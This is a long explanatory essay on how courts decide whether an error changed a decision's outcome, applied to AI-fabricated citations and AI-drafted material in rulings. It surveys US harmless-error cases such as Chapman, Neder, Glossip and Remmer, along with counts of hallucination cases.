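# Judging whether an AI-introduced error changed the outcome

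## What it means for an error to matter

In most legal systems, a court that finds a mistake in a decision usually asks whether the mistake changed the result, or might have. If it did not, the court lets the decision stand, and lawyers call the mistake a harmless error. Judges now have to apply this long-standing doctrine to errors from generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request and sometimes invents court cases.

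One such error occurred in Georgia, where Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not searched hard enough for her before he gave notice of the suit by publication. The trial court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), an opinion by Judge Watkins, the state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

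Relying on invented cases was clearly an error, because a court may not base a ruling on precedents that don't exist. Whether the error mattered is much harder to judge. The husband may have searched diligently, in which case genuine Georgia law would have led to the same refusal and a new hearing would only repeat it. But the invented cases may instead have changed the outcome, and nobody can tell from the order which happened.

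### What a reviewing court can do

In English-speaking countries, the losing side in a case usually appeals by asking a higher court to look for mistakes in what the lower court did. The higher court normally works from the record, which consists of the parties' filings, the evidence the trial court admitted and the transcript of the hearing. It decides questions of law itself, but on questions of fact it mostly defers to the judge or jury who heard the witnesses. In judicial review, a court examines a decision by a public body, such as a benefits agency or an immigration minister, and asks whether the body acted lawfully, not whether the court would have made the same choice.

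In this setting, an error is a departure from the law that governs the decision. The decision-maker may have applied the wrong rule, considered something irrelevant, refused to hear one side or made a finding without evidence. A judge has usually made no error merely by weighing the evidence differently from how the appeal judges would have.

A court that finds an error can affirm the decision, which leaves it standing, or reverse it, which replaces the result with the opposite one. It can also vacate and remand, which cancels the decision and sends the matter back to be decided again, or sometimes decide the whole matter afresh. The choice depends a good deal on whose decision it was to make. When the dispute is purely about law, appeal judges are as well placed as the trial judge and can give the right answer themselves. They may even uphold a ruling whose reasons were wrong if the result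 was correct on other grounds, a practice known as the right-result rule. When the decision depends on facts or discretion, doing the same would mean making a choice that the law gave to somebody else, which is the usual reason for a remand.

The Georgia judges were also limited to correcting errors of law and could not hear new evidence or settle disputed facts. So although the order appeared to come from the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two fictitious cases in her own filing, the judges declined to find "who (or what)" had put them in the order.

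### The effect test and the same-result test

Prejudice is the legal term for the harm an error does to a party when it affected the result or may have done so. To identify it, a court has to consider what would have happened without the error. Courts do this in two quite different ways, and they do not always make clear which one they are using.

A court applying the effect test asks whether the error influenced the actual decision, while a court applying the same-result test asks whether a decision-maker acting properly would have reached the same result.

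Suppose a town requires taxi drivers to be at least 21 and lets its licensing officer refuse anyone she thinks unsafe. She confuses one applicant with a namesake who has a conviction for dangerous driving and refuses him, giving the conviction as her only reason. He later turns out to be 20. The error mattered on the effect test, because it supplied her only reason, but not on the same-result test, because an officer with the correct file would have had to refuse him for his age.

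The same-result test is appealing here because a second refusal would do nothing for the applicant and would take up everyone's time. If the man were instead 30, with two old speeding fines that the officer may hold against him but need not, the effect test would give the same answer as before. The same-result test would give no clear answer, because some careful officers would grant the licence and others would refuse it. A court that declares the error harmless in practice exercises the officer's discretion for her, and the applicant never gets a decision on his own record from the officer whose job it was to make one. Defenders of the effect test think he is owed that decision even if he would probably lose.

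Legislatures and courts have adopted different tests. Since 2015 Parliament has required the High Court in England and Wales to refuse a remedy in judicial review when it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the error, unless reasons of exceptional public interest justify granting one. That is a same-result test with a fairly high threshold. American courts lean towards the effect test when they review constitutional errors in criminal trials under *Chapman v. California*.

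The outcome of the thirty-year-old's case also depends on who bears the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the court. Whoever bears it loses when the evidence leaves the question open. The applicant therefore loses if he must show that he would have got his licence, but wins on the same facts if the town must show that it would have refused him anyway. The required degree of certainty matters too, since "more likely than not" is much harder for an applicant to prove than "realistically possible". A court may also start from a presumption of prejudice, a rule that it must assume harm, either until somebody disproves it or conclusively. In American criminal law, the few mistakes known as structural errors require reversal without any inquiry into their effect.

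### How AI errors get into a decision

Most known AI errors appear in a party's own filings. A lawyer, or a person without one, asks a chatbot for supporting cases and files what comes back. If the other side or the judge looks the cases up, the error goes no further. In American trial courts, an error can reach the court's order partly because judges often invite one side to draft the order and then sign it. In Shahid's case the order, on its face, was written by her husband's lawyer. The same thing can happen when much more is at stake. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), Justice Land of the Georgia Supreme Court described a prosecutor who filed a brief citing nonexistent cases and then largely prepared the order denying a new trial to a woman serving life for murder.

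Evidence can also bring AI material into a case, and the ruling may show no sign of it. In an English case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. He asked it for a victim personal statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. Victims or their families use these statements to describe the harm done to them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), the Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. It nonetheless dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence.

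AI errors can also enter a decision through a draft that a clerk, intern or official writes for the decision-maker. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that an intern had used generative AI in one judge's chambers and a law clerk in the other's, and that neither judge caught the mistakes. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that one of the judges, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, said the clerk's draft had reached the public docket by mistake.

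Some judges use AI drafts deliberately. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, uses AI for the initial drafts of some orders. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, had an AI tool draft findings in a case he had already decided, to compare them with the 130 pages he had written himself. He estimated that judges could issue such a ruling in two months instead of ten, provided they checked the draft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). In a Northwestern University survey cited in 2026 by ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, more than 60 percent of federal judges were using AI tools. That figure covers any use, so it doesn't show how many rulings begin as AI drafts.

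With scores and recommendations, a human still writes the decision. A program rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or how risky a benefit claim looks, and the judge or caseworker sees the rating along with the rest of the file. The error might be a wrong entry in the person's record or a flaw in the model. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) lists sentencing, bail and the allocation of resources as decisions that biased systems could influence. A judge may mention the score only briefly or not at all, so a reviewing court can have little evidence of how it affected the decision.

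In a fully automated decision, nobody looks at the individual case. For example, a program compares a claimant's declared income with tax data and stops the payments. The effect test is almost too easy to meet here, because if the income figure was wrong and the program used it, the figure affected the result. The same-result test is harder to apply because the proper comparison is unclear. It could be what the same program would have decided with the right figure, or what an official who could have listened to an explanation would have decided.

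### Why it is hard to tell afterwards

Often nobody discloses that an AI tool was used, and courts tend to infer it from the invented citation. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the largest database of such cases. The database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" for 321 of them and "Unidentified" for another 145. A party who does not object to an error in time can lose the right to complain about it, which lawyers call forfeiture, and it is difficult to object to AI use that the other side or the judge's staff never mentioned.

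Invented citations also look right. A language model builds text by predicting likely next words, and it produces invented and genuine citations by the same process, so an invented one has the usual party names, volume number and date. Thomson Reuters adds that people tend to treat such text as authoritative. (The company sells legal research software, and its advice to choose professional tools over general chatbots deserves some caution because UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools of that kind.) *Handling Hallucinations* also describes how a New York judge, sanctioning lawyers in 2023 for citing a made-up decision, attached a copy to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first included the full text and added links to the fake cases cited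 in it.

The last difficulty is that decision-makers may not know whether an error influenced them. A judge who read a draft or a risk score before forming a view cannot know what view she would have formed without it. She can honestly say that it made no difference and be wrong, so her word is evidence but not proof. A fabricated case cited in an order at least shows that the error reached the text, though a clerk may have added the citation after the judge had made up her mind.

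### How many cases are known

Vaquill analysed a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, began compiling in April 2023. It covers court decisions from around the world that dealt with hallucinated material, mostly fabricated cases, quotations or sources. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. A year earlier the worldwide total was 486, according to Cronkite News (2025). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

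These are minimum figures. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) adds that many fabrications go unnoticed, judges do not always mention the ones they notice, and most American rulings come from state trial courts whose decisions never reach the searchable databases.

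In each of three counts, two percent or less of the known cases involve a court's own ruling. Charlotin counted four out of nearly 250 in August 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025), and Cronkite News reported two judges among 324 American cases that October. Of the 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for 19 to 29 May 2026, one names a judge alongside a lawyer: *H. C. v. Contreras*, in which a California appeal court reversed the judgment and remanded the case. There is no exact figure for October 2026. Vaquill found about 20 American entries that name neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, but these include experts and prosecutors and exclude any entry that names both a lawyer and a judge.

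So the database mainly records fabrications that somebody caught before they could do much harm to the result. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers win despite their fake citations "because they were right on the merits" (Citizen Digital, *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*). The database doesn't show how many fabrications went uncaught and shaped a ruling. A low count of faulty court orders is weak evidence that such orders are rare, because an opponent has a strong reason to check a brief, but hardly anyone checks the citations in a judgment. The errors in the New Jersey ruling that Judge Julien Neals withdrew came to light only because lawyers in another case tried to cite it as precedent.

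## Chapman v. California: when a criminal conviction survives an error

American judges have been able to uphold a criminal conviction despite a real error at trial for only about a century. Before that, most American appeal courts followed an English rule, championed by the judge Baron Parke, that any error of substance required overturning the verdict. Justice Harlan, who told this history in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Chapman v. California* (1967), thought the courts had kept the rule because criminal penalties were so harsh.

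The rule gave defence lawyers a reason to want mistakes. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), Supreme Court Justice Rutledge described criminal trials as a game in which lawyers planted errors in the record, won an appeal and then did the same again. Reformers such as William Howard Taft, later the chief justice, and the legal scholar Roscoe Pound campaigned against the rule. California's voters adopted a harmless-error rule in 1911, Congress passed one for the federal courts in 1919, and by 1967 every state had one. The federal statute required judges to disregard errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights". It did not specify how much effect was too much, or what judges should do when they were unsure.

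### Kotteakos: errors that break an ordinary rule

In Kotteakos, a fraud case, a broker named Simon Brown had helped customers get federally insured home-improvement loans with false applications. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate groups whose only link was Brown. The trial judge told the jurors that there was one conspiracy, and that they could use the acts of any member as evidence against all the others. They convicted seven people. The federal appeal court recognized the mistake but upheld the convictions because guilt was "so manifest".

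The Supreme Court reversed. Rutledge wrote that appeal judges had to work out what effect the error had on the jurors, or might reasonably have had, and that it was not enough for the untainted evidence to support a conviction. If the judges are sure the error had no influence or only a very slight one, the verdict stands. If they cannot say with fair assurance that the error did not substantially sway the verdict, or if they are left in "grave doubt", they must overturn the conviction. Rutledge warned that judges easily forget this effect test "when the sense of guilt comes strongly from the record".

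In Kotteakos v. United States, Justice Rutledge declined to set a single rule for the burden of proof. Following a congressional report, he put the burden on the complaining party when the error was merely technical, and on the side defending the verdict when the error was of a kind that naturally does harm. Under the "grave doubt" rule, a judge who has grave doubt about whether the error affected the verdict must decide for the defendant. Federal courts still use the Kotteakos test for errors that break a statute or a rule of evidence but not the Constitution.

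### Chapman: errors that break the Constitution

A California jury convicted Ruth Elizabeth Chapman and Thomas LeRoy Teale of robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. She was sentenced to life in prison and he was sentenced to death. Neither had testified, and the state's constitution then allowed the prosecutor to hold that against them, which he did throughout his argument. For instance, he asked why Chapman had bought two pistols, and said that because she had not testified to explain, any inference the jurors drew would be adverse. The judge also told the jurors that they could draw such inferences. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in *Griffin v. California* that comments like these penalise people for using their constitutional right not to testify.

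The California Supreme Court accepted that the two defendants had been denied a constitutional right, but it upheld their convictions. The state's rule allowed reversal only for a "miscarriage of justice", and the court considered the evidence against Teale overwhelming.

Chapman and Teale asked the US Supreme Court to hold that every constitutional error requires a new trial. Justice Black refused, because some such errors are too small to matter. He also refused to follow the California courts, which he thought had perhaps overemphasised "overwhelming evidence". He held that a court may treat a constitutional error as harmless only if the state proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error "did not contribute to the verdict obtained". The state bears this burden because it benefited from the error. Black added that a few violations, such as trial before a biased judge, can never be harmless.

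Black conceded that the circumstantial case was reasonably strong. But the prosecutor and the judge had told the jury, in what he called a "machine-gun repetition", to treat the defendants' silence as proof, and he thought honest jurors who had not heard this might well have acquitted. The state had therefore not met its burden. Black's standard is an effect test, because it concerns whether the comments contributed to the verdict. Yet he applied it partly by considering what other jurors might have decided without the comments, which belongs to the same-result test. He never separates the two tests in the opinion, and this led to the later disagreement over Chapman.

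Harlan would have upheld the convictions on the same record. The defendants had been the last customers in the bar, Chapman had bought a .22 pistol similar to the murder weapon five days earlier, Teale had it when the police arrested him, and blood of the victim's type was on the floor mat of their car. Harlan also thought that the Court should not have imposed its own formula on the states. California required a new trial when a better result for the defendant was "reasonably probable", and he called the distinction between that and Black's "reasonable possibility" essentially esoteric. The difference is larger than he allowed, because a court that thinks acquittal was possible but unlikely must uphold the conviction on California's test and overturn it on Black's.

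Justice Stewart agreed with the result but wanted convictions reversed automatically when a prosecutor had commented on a defendant's silence. He thought the justices were hardly qualified to judge, trial by trial, how much such comments had swayed a jury.

Black never explained where the rule gets its authority. According to Greabe (2016), in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited*, some scholars think the Constitution requires it, while others regard it as judge-made law that protects constitutional rights. The dispute matters in practice because Congress could presumably relax a judge-made rule, and Black wrote that the Court was acting in the absence of legislation.

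The test also applies when a judge, not a jury, made the decision. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), prosecutors had used a coerced confession at a murder trial. According to the summary in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the Supreme Court considered the sentence separately. The sentencing judge had relied on evidence that appeared only in Fulminante's two confessions, so the Court could not say beyond a reasonable doubt that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the coerced one. The justices could reach that conclusion fairly easily because the judge, unlike a jury, had given reasons.

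### Strickland: errors by the defendant's own lawyer

The burden moves to the defendant when he claims that his own lawyer was incompetent. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the Supreme Court required him to show that the lawyer's work fell below a reasonable professional standard, and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the lawyer's mistakes. The Court defined a reasonable probability as one sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome. Someone who challenges an agency's decision must generally show harm too, though under a different test.

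Strickland is a same-result test with a fairly low threshold. The defendant bears the burden of proof, but he can succeed even if a properly defended trial would probably still have ended in conviction.

The three tests can therefore lead to different outcomes on much the same evidence. Suppose that appeal judges think the jury would probably have convicted without the error but see a real chance that it would not. If the error was constitutional, the defendant gets a new trial, because the state has not proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the error made no difference. If the trial judge broke a rule of evidence, the outcome depends on whether the appeal judges' belief that a conviction was probable amounts to the fair assurance that Rutledge required. If the error was the defence lawyer's, the defendant has to persuade the judges that the chance of a different verdict was large enough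 to undermine their confidence in the one the jury reached.

### Sullivan and Neder: which jury counts

The ambiguity in Black's opinion became critical in two cases about faulty jury instructions. In the Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the trial judge had defined reasonable doubt in almost the same words the Court had already held unconstitutional. The jury convicted Sullivan of first-degree murder, and he was sentenced to death. Louisiana's highest court accepted that the definition was wrong but found the error harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

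The justices unanimously disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that judges applying Chapman must consider the error's effect on the verdict in the case at hand, not its likely effect on a reasonable jury. They must decide whether the verdict the jurors actually returned was "surely unattributable to the error". It is not enough that a jury would surely have convicted in a trial without the error. Sullivan's jurors had used the wrong standard of proof, so they had never found him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, and an appeal court had no valid verdict to examine.

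The Supreme Court went the other way in *Neder v. United States* (1999). Ellis Neder, a Florida lawyer and property developer, had obtained more than $7 million through fraudulent bank loans and left about $5 million of income off his tax returns. The tax offence requires a material false statement, meaning one capable of influencing the tax authorities. The trial judge, following precedent at the time, decided materiality himself and told the jurors they need not consider it. Under a later Supreme Court ruling, this was a constitutional error, because a jury must decide every element of a crime.

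Sullivan's approach was awkward for the government because Neder's jury had never made a finding on materiality. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for five justices, still upheld the tax convictions. He asked whether it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt that "a rational jury would have found the defendant ...". Neder had not disputed at trial that the unreported millions were material. He had argued that the money was not income because he intended to repay the loans. Rehnquist added, in the majority opinion reproduced on FindLaw, that a court should not call the error harmless if the defendant contested the missing element and offered enough evidence to support a finding in his favour.

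Sullivan uses an effect test and Neder a same-result test, though each is presented as an application of Chapman. In Neder, Rehnquist acknowledged that part of Sullivan's reasoning supported the defendant's argument, but said that this part did not fit the Court's other decisions on faulty instructions. He did not overrule Sullivan, so a lawyer can still cite either case.

### Why the choice decides cases with overwhelming evidence

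Suppose a shop's camera films a robber's face, his fingerprints are on the till and the cashier picks him out of a line-up. He stays silent at his trial, and the prosecutor spends most of her closing speech telling the jurors that an innocent man would have testified. The speech may well have convinced them. If the court asks whether the speech contributed to these jurors' verdict, the state will struggle to prove that it didn't. If the court asks whether a rational jury would have convicted without the speech, the conviction easily survives, because no rational jury would acquit on that evidence.

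The two approaches usually agree. If the evidence was weak and the error damaging, the defendant gets a new trial under either, and a passing remark that the jurors barely noticed is harmless under either. They lead to different results when the error probably influenced the jury but the rest of the case was strong, which is common because prosecutors tend to bring strong cases. The Supreme Court has at times treated the strength of the evidence as decisive. In *Harrington v. California* (1969), two years after *Chapman*, it upheld a murder conviction despite a constitutional error because the remaining evidence was overwhelming.

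The main criticism of this practice is that it turns appeal judges into jurors. Scalia (1999) made this criticism most fully in *Neder v. United States*, dissenting with two colleagues. He argued that the Constitution leaves guilt to the jury precisely because it does not trust judges to decide it. A trial judge had wrongly decided one element of Neder's guilt, and the appeal judges were curing that error by deciding the element themselves. Carter (2001), in *The Sporting Approach to Harmless Error*, called *Neder* a "No Harm, No Foul" debacle, borrowing a phrase that basketball referees use for contact that does not affect the play.

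He illustrated the point with a restaurant order. If he orders for his wife while she is away from the table, the choice is not hers, even if he knows what she would have picked. If she has already ordered and he tells the waiter to keep her order although the side dish has changed, the choice is still hers, even if he is wrong about whether she would have switched. On this view, judges may guess whether an error would have changed a verdict that a jury reached, but they may not supply all or part of a verdict that no jury reached.

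Scalia would still have treated a missing finding as harmless, but only when the facts that the jury did find necessarily included it. Justice Stevens thought that Neder's case met that condition, because the jurors had found that Neder falsely reported his total income, which is obviously material to tax. Scalia answered that jurors are entitled to apply their own logic, "or illogic", and that Stevens was really describing what any reasonable jury would have concluded. He also asked the majority why, if judges can supply one uncontested element, they could not supply a second, such as whether the defendant had signed the return.

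Rehnquist made the good practical point that a new trial would have gone over the disputed issues, which the first jury had already decided under proper instructions, and nobody would have argued about materiality. He added that every harmless-error ruling involves some guesswork about jurors, including the rulings Scalia accepted. He said the court only checks whether the record contains evidence that could rationally lead to a different finding, and, quoting Roger Traynor, a former chief justice of California, he denied that this makes it "in effect a second jury".

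Scalia thought fears of mass reversals were groundless because his strict approach would apply only where the defence had objected. A defendant who did not object faces a harder test and must show, among other things, that the error seriously affected the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings.

Rehnquist's reply is convincing when nobody disputed the element, but it is weaker when the evidence is "overwhelming" only if one believes the state's witnesses. A judge must then decide from a transcript whom to believe, which is the job of the jurors who saw the witnesses testify. The effect test also has a weakness, because jurors deliberate in secret and give no reasons. Judges have to infer what influenced the jurors mostly from the importance of the error at trial and the strength of the rest of the case.

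### Glossip: false testimony that nobody corrected

The closest settled analogue to an uncorrected fabrication is a witness's false testimony. In 1997 Justin Sneed beat Barry Van Treese, the owner of an Oklahoma City hotel, to death with a baseball bat. Sneed avoided the death penalty by testifying that the hotel's manager, Richard Glossip, had offered him thousands of dollars to do it. No other witness or physical evidence showed that Glossip had arranged the killing. A jury convicted Glossip, and he received a death sentence. Oklahoma's criminal appeals court overturned the verdict because Glossip's lawyer had failed to question Sneed about his many inconsistent statements, but in 2004 a second jury convicted Glossip and he was again sentenced to death.

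At the second trial Sneed said that he had asked for cold medicine in jail, that the staff had somehow given him lithium, and that he had never seen a psychiatrist. In fact the jail's psychiatrist, Larry Trombka, had treated him with lithium for bipolar disorder. Nearly two decades later the state released boxes of papers it had withheld, including the prosecutor's notes of an interview with Sneed, in which she had written "on Lithium?" and "Dr Trumpet?". Oklahoma's attorney general conceded that the prosecution had knowingly let false testimony stand and asked for a new trial. The state court refused, but the Supreme Court ordered one in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), with Justice Sotomayor writing for five justices.

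Justice Sotomayor applied a rule from *Napue v. Illinois* (1959). The defendant must show that the prosecution knowingly solicited false testimony or knowingly left it uncorrected. He gets a new trial if there is any reasonable likelihood that the testimony could have affected the jury's judgment. She equated this with the *Chapman* standard, so in effect the state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict.

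The justices disagreed about what to compare the actual trial with. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that the false statement itself had to matter, and that a witness's medical condition was patently immaterial. Sotomayor thought the error was the prosecutor's failure to correct the statement, so she compared the actual trial with one in which the prosecutor corrected her main witness and the jurors learned that he was willing to lie to them under oath. The truth about Sneed's condition would also have weakened the state's theory that he was like a "Rottweiler puppy" with its trainer, harmless without Glossip. According to Trombka, drugs such as methamphetamine, which Sneed admitted using, can make someone with bipolar disorder more paranoid or violent.

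A lawyer whom the Court had appointed to defend the state court's ruling applied the overwhelming-evidence argument to Sneed's credibility instead of Glossip's guilt. He said the jurors already knew that Sneed had lied to the police, used drugs and taken lithium, so further damage to his credibility would have changed nothing. Sotomayor replied that if the evidence against Sneed's credibility was already that strong, no reasonable jury could have convicted Glossip. She asked both whether the error could have contributed to the verdict and what a reasonable decision-maker would have done with the truth. Both questions led to the same answer in this case, so her opinion does not settle the conflict between Sullivan and Neder.

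Justice Barrett agreed that a juror might have stopped trusting Sneed entirely if his testimony had been corrected. But she would have sent the case back to Oklahoma, because the prosecutor's notes could be read in several ways and no lower court had made findings about them. Whether an error occurred can therefore depend on what a few handwritten words show about what someone knew, and courts decide that before they consider harm.

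Some of Sotomayor's reasoning would carry over to invented citations. If the comparison is with a case in which somebody exposed the fabrication, the judge in that case would have disregarded the citation and also learned that the lawyer had not checked the brief, which might have made her doubt the rest of it. The state court had also reasoned that Glossip's lawyers knew or should have known about the lithium, but Sotomayor rejected that excuse because the state has the duty to correct false testimony. A defendant who missed a fictitious case cited by the prosecutor could make a similar argument.

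The rule is much narrower than that. It applies only to prosecutors, so it would not have helped Nimat Shahid in her divorce. It also concerns evidence, whereas an invented precedent misstates the law, which an appeal court can look up for itself. Finally, the prosecutor must know that the evidence is false. The prosecutor in Hannah Payne's murder case filed a brief that cited nonexistent cases, but a lawyer who copies citations from a chatbot without checking them usually does not know that they are false. Under the rule as Sotomayor stated it, such carelessness would not put the burden on the state.

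## Remmer v. United States: when prejudice is presumed

The rule that won Richard Glossip a new trial applies only when prosecutors knew that testimony was false. But when information or pressure from outside the trial reaches a juror, American courts presume that it did harm, even if nobody intended any, and require the party defending the verdict to prove that it didn't.

### A bribe that may have been a joke

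Bones Remmer, who had run gambling houses in Nevada, stood trial in a federal court for evading income tax. During the trial an outsider suggested to a juror, later the foreman, that he could profit from a verdict for Remmer. The juror told the judge, who told the prosecutors, and they brought in the FBI. The judge and the prosecutors read the FBI's report without the defence, apparently concluded that the remark was a joke and took it no further. Remmer learned about it from the newspapers after the jury had convicted him. The lower courts refused him a new trial because he had not shown any harm.

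In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), Justice Minton wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that any private contact with a juror about the case is "presumptively prejudicial" unless it follows the court's rules and the parties know about it. The government bears a heavy burden to rebut the presumption, and can do so only after a hearing that includes the defendant. Remmer could not show prejudice himself, since only the judge, the prosecutors and the FBI knew what had happened with the juror in his case. The Court sent the case back for a hearing.

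The evidence showed that the outsider, a former craps dealer named Satterly, had visited the juror, an insurance broker named Smith, about a policy. Satterly said that Remmer had about $300,000 "under the table" and asked why Smith didn't make a deal with him. Smith answered that he was on the jury. An FBI agent then interviewed Smith during a recess, and Smith heard nothing more about the investigation until after the trial. On the drive home after the verdict, he told another juror that he had been under "terrific pressure". The trial judge still found that the agent's visit had no effect on Smith's judgment.

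In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Remmer v. United States* (1956), Minton ordered a new trial because nobody, including Smith, could say that the episode had left him free to act as a juror should. Minton did not weigh the tax evidence. This is an effect test in which any doubt counts against the government. He also didn't need to decide which way the pressure had pushed Smith. Satterly wanted an acquittal, but a worried juror might vote to convict partly to show that nobody had bought him.

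A year later, in *Gold v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered another new trial because an official inquiry had accidentally intruded on a jury. It reasoned that the lack of intent did not remove the intrusion's effect. AI errors are usually accidental too, so a similar rule would suit them better than one that depends on what a prosecutor knew.

### How later courts narrowed the presumption

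The Supreme Court's later cases on outside influence each had some complication. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), a juror had applied for a job with the prosecutor's office during the trial, and the defence found out only after the verdict. The justices held that the defendant was entitled only to a hearing at which he could try to prove that the juror was actually biased. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), two alternate jurors, who are possible substitutes, had sat in on the deliberations. The justices asked whether this had affected the deliberations "and thereby" the verdict. The defendants had the burden of proving that it had, because they had not objected in time, and they lost because they could not show that the alternates had joined in or inhibited the other jurors.

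The regional federal appeals courts, known as circuits, disagree about how much of the presumption is left. Maund's lawyers, Hudson, Froehle and Thomas (2026), say in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a request for Supreme Court review, that the Second and Ninth Circuits still put the burden on the government. The Ninth Circuit applies the presumption only to contacts that pose a credible risk of influencing the verdict. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, is the only one that requires the defendant to prove prejudice. Some contacts are too innocuous to help any defendant. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, describes a Tenth Circuit case in which the court let the sentence stand after jurors had called an IT technician into their room to help with video equipment.

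In 2023, a jury convicted the client, a businessman named Erik Maund, of conspiring to have two people murdered in Nashville. More than two months after the verdict, court staff discovered that the jurors had received ten exhibits that the judge had never admitted. One was a recording in which a co-defendant, Bryon Brockway, said that the third defendant, Adam Carey, had known nothing. This hurt Maund, who argued that Carey had acted without his input. Carey had wanted the jurors to hear the recording, but he gave up the idea because the judge would then have admitted testimony that Carey had dismissed the victims as people nobody cared about. The jurors therefore had the recording but never heard that testimony.

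The trial judge ordered new trials for all three men. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Maund* (2026), Judge Ritz reversed that order. He did not decide who bore the burden of proof, because he thought the error was harmless even if the government had to prove that beyond a reasonable doubt. He accepted that the recording might "mildly undermine" Maund's defence. But the government also had a recorded phone call, the testimony of the security contractor Maund had hired, and bank records showing that Maund had sent the contractor about $150,000 on the afternoon of the murders. Ritz concluded that the verdict would have been the same.

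Hudson and colleagues object that this is the wrong test, because the Supreme Court did not weigh the evidence of guilt in either Remmer opinion or in *Mattox v. United States* (1892), where a bailiff had told jurors that the defendant had killed other people. They add that the contractor admitted lying repeatedly, that Maund's words on the call were ambiguous, and that the same jury acquitted him of kidnapping on the same evidence. Their reading of the old cases is fair, but the Court has never said that the strength of the evidence is irrelevant, and the words "and thereby" in Olano can support either side. Sullivan and Neder differ in the same way. Maund should win under an effect test, because the jurors considered the recording and it plausibly hurt him. Under a same-result test, the outcome depends on whether the judges believe the contractor.

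Another appeal court was stricter with the government in a tax case that Devin's Digest (2026), a legal blog, covered in May. A racially biased juror had sat through most of the deliberations and made biased comments during them. The trial judge removed the juror and accepted a verdict from the other eleven. The appeal judges applied a strong presumption of prejudice and held that the government had not met its heavy burden of rebutting it.

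Tennessee has extended the presumption to civil trials. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the state's Supreme Court now requires the losing party to show that material outside information more likely than not reached the jury. Courts then presume prejudice unless the winner disproves it. The trial court had required clear and convincing evidence that the information affected the decision, which a losing party can rarely get.

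### Why jurors may not say what swayed them

Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) mostly bars courts from asking jurors the questions that would resolve many of these disputes. After the verdict, a juror may not testify about what jurors said in deliberations, how she reasoned or what affected anyone's vote. She may testify that outside information or influence reached the jury. So she can tell the judge that she looked up the defendant online and what she read, but not whether it persuaded her. The rule lets jurors speak freely, protects them from questioning by losing parties, and stops them from undoing a verdict by changing their minds.

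Ritz illustrated the distinction with examples from earlier cases. A juror may report that someone threatened her family, or that a bailiff called the defendant wicked, but not that another juror bullied her into a guilty vote. The information need only come from outside the jury, so it did not matter in Maund's case that the court itself had supplied the exhibits.

Judges therefore use an objective test, establishing what reached the jurors and then estimating its likely effect on an ordinary one. According to Hudson and colleagues, the Second Circuit considers a "typical juror" and Nevada's highest court considers an average, hypothetical one. Minton, writing nearly two decades before the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, relied instead on what Smith had said about his own worries.

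The objective test is useful because jurors may be wrong about what influenced them, as may judges who read a draft before making up their minds. Its drawback is that courts sometimes have to ignore serious allegations. The Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Stacey Ian Humphreys, Petitioner v. Shawn Emmons, Warden* describes a Georgia death row prisoner who challenged his conviction with testimony from jurors. Georgia's version of the rule excluded it, and in October 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The justices made one notable exception, in 2017, for a juror who clearly relied on racial stereotypes to convict.

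### Jurors who consult chatbots

A juror who asks a chatbot about the case gets information from outside the jury, so Rule 606(b) allows her to testify about the question and the answer. In most federal courts, an answer that bears on the issues in a criminal trial should also raise the presumption of prejudice. No known ruling from 2025 or 2026 decides whether a juror's use of a chatbot prejudiced the losing side. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) reported in June that no court was known to have overturned a civil verdict for this reason. An undated article in Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, mentions no case of a juror consulting AI but predicts that one will come soon.

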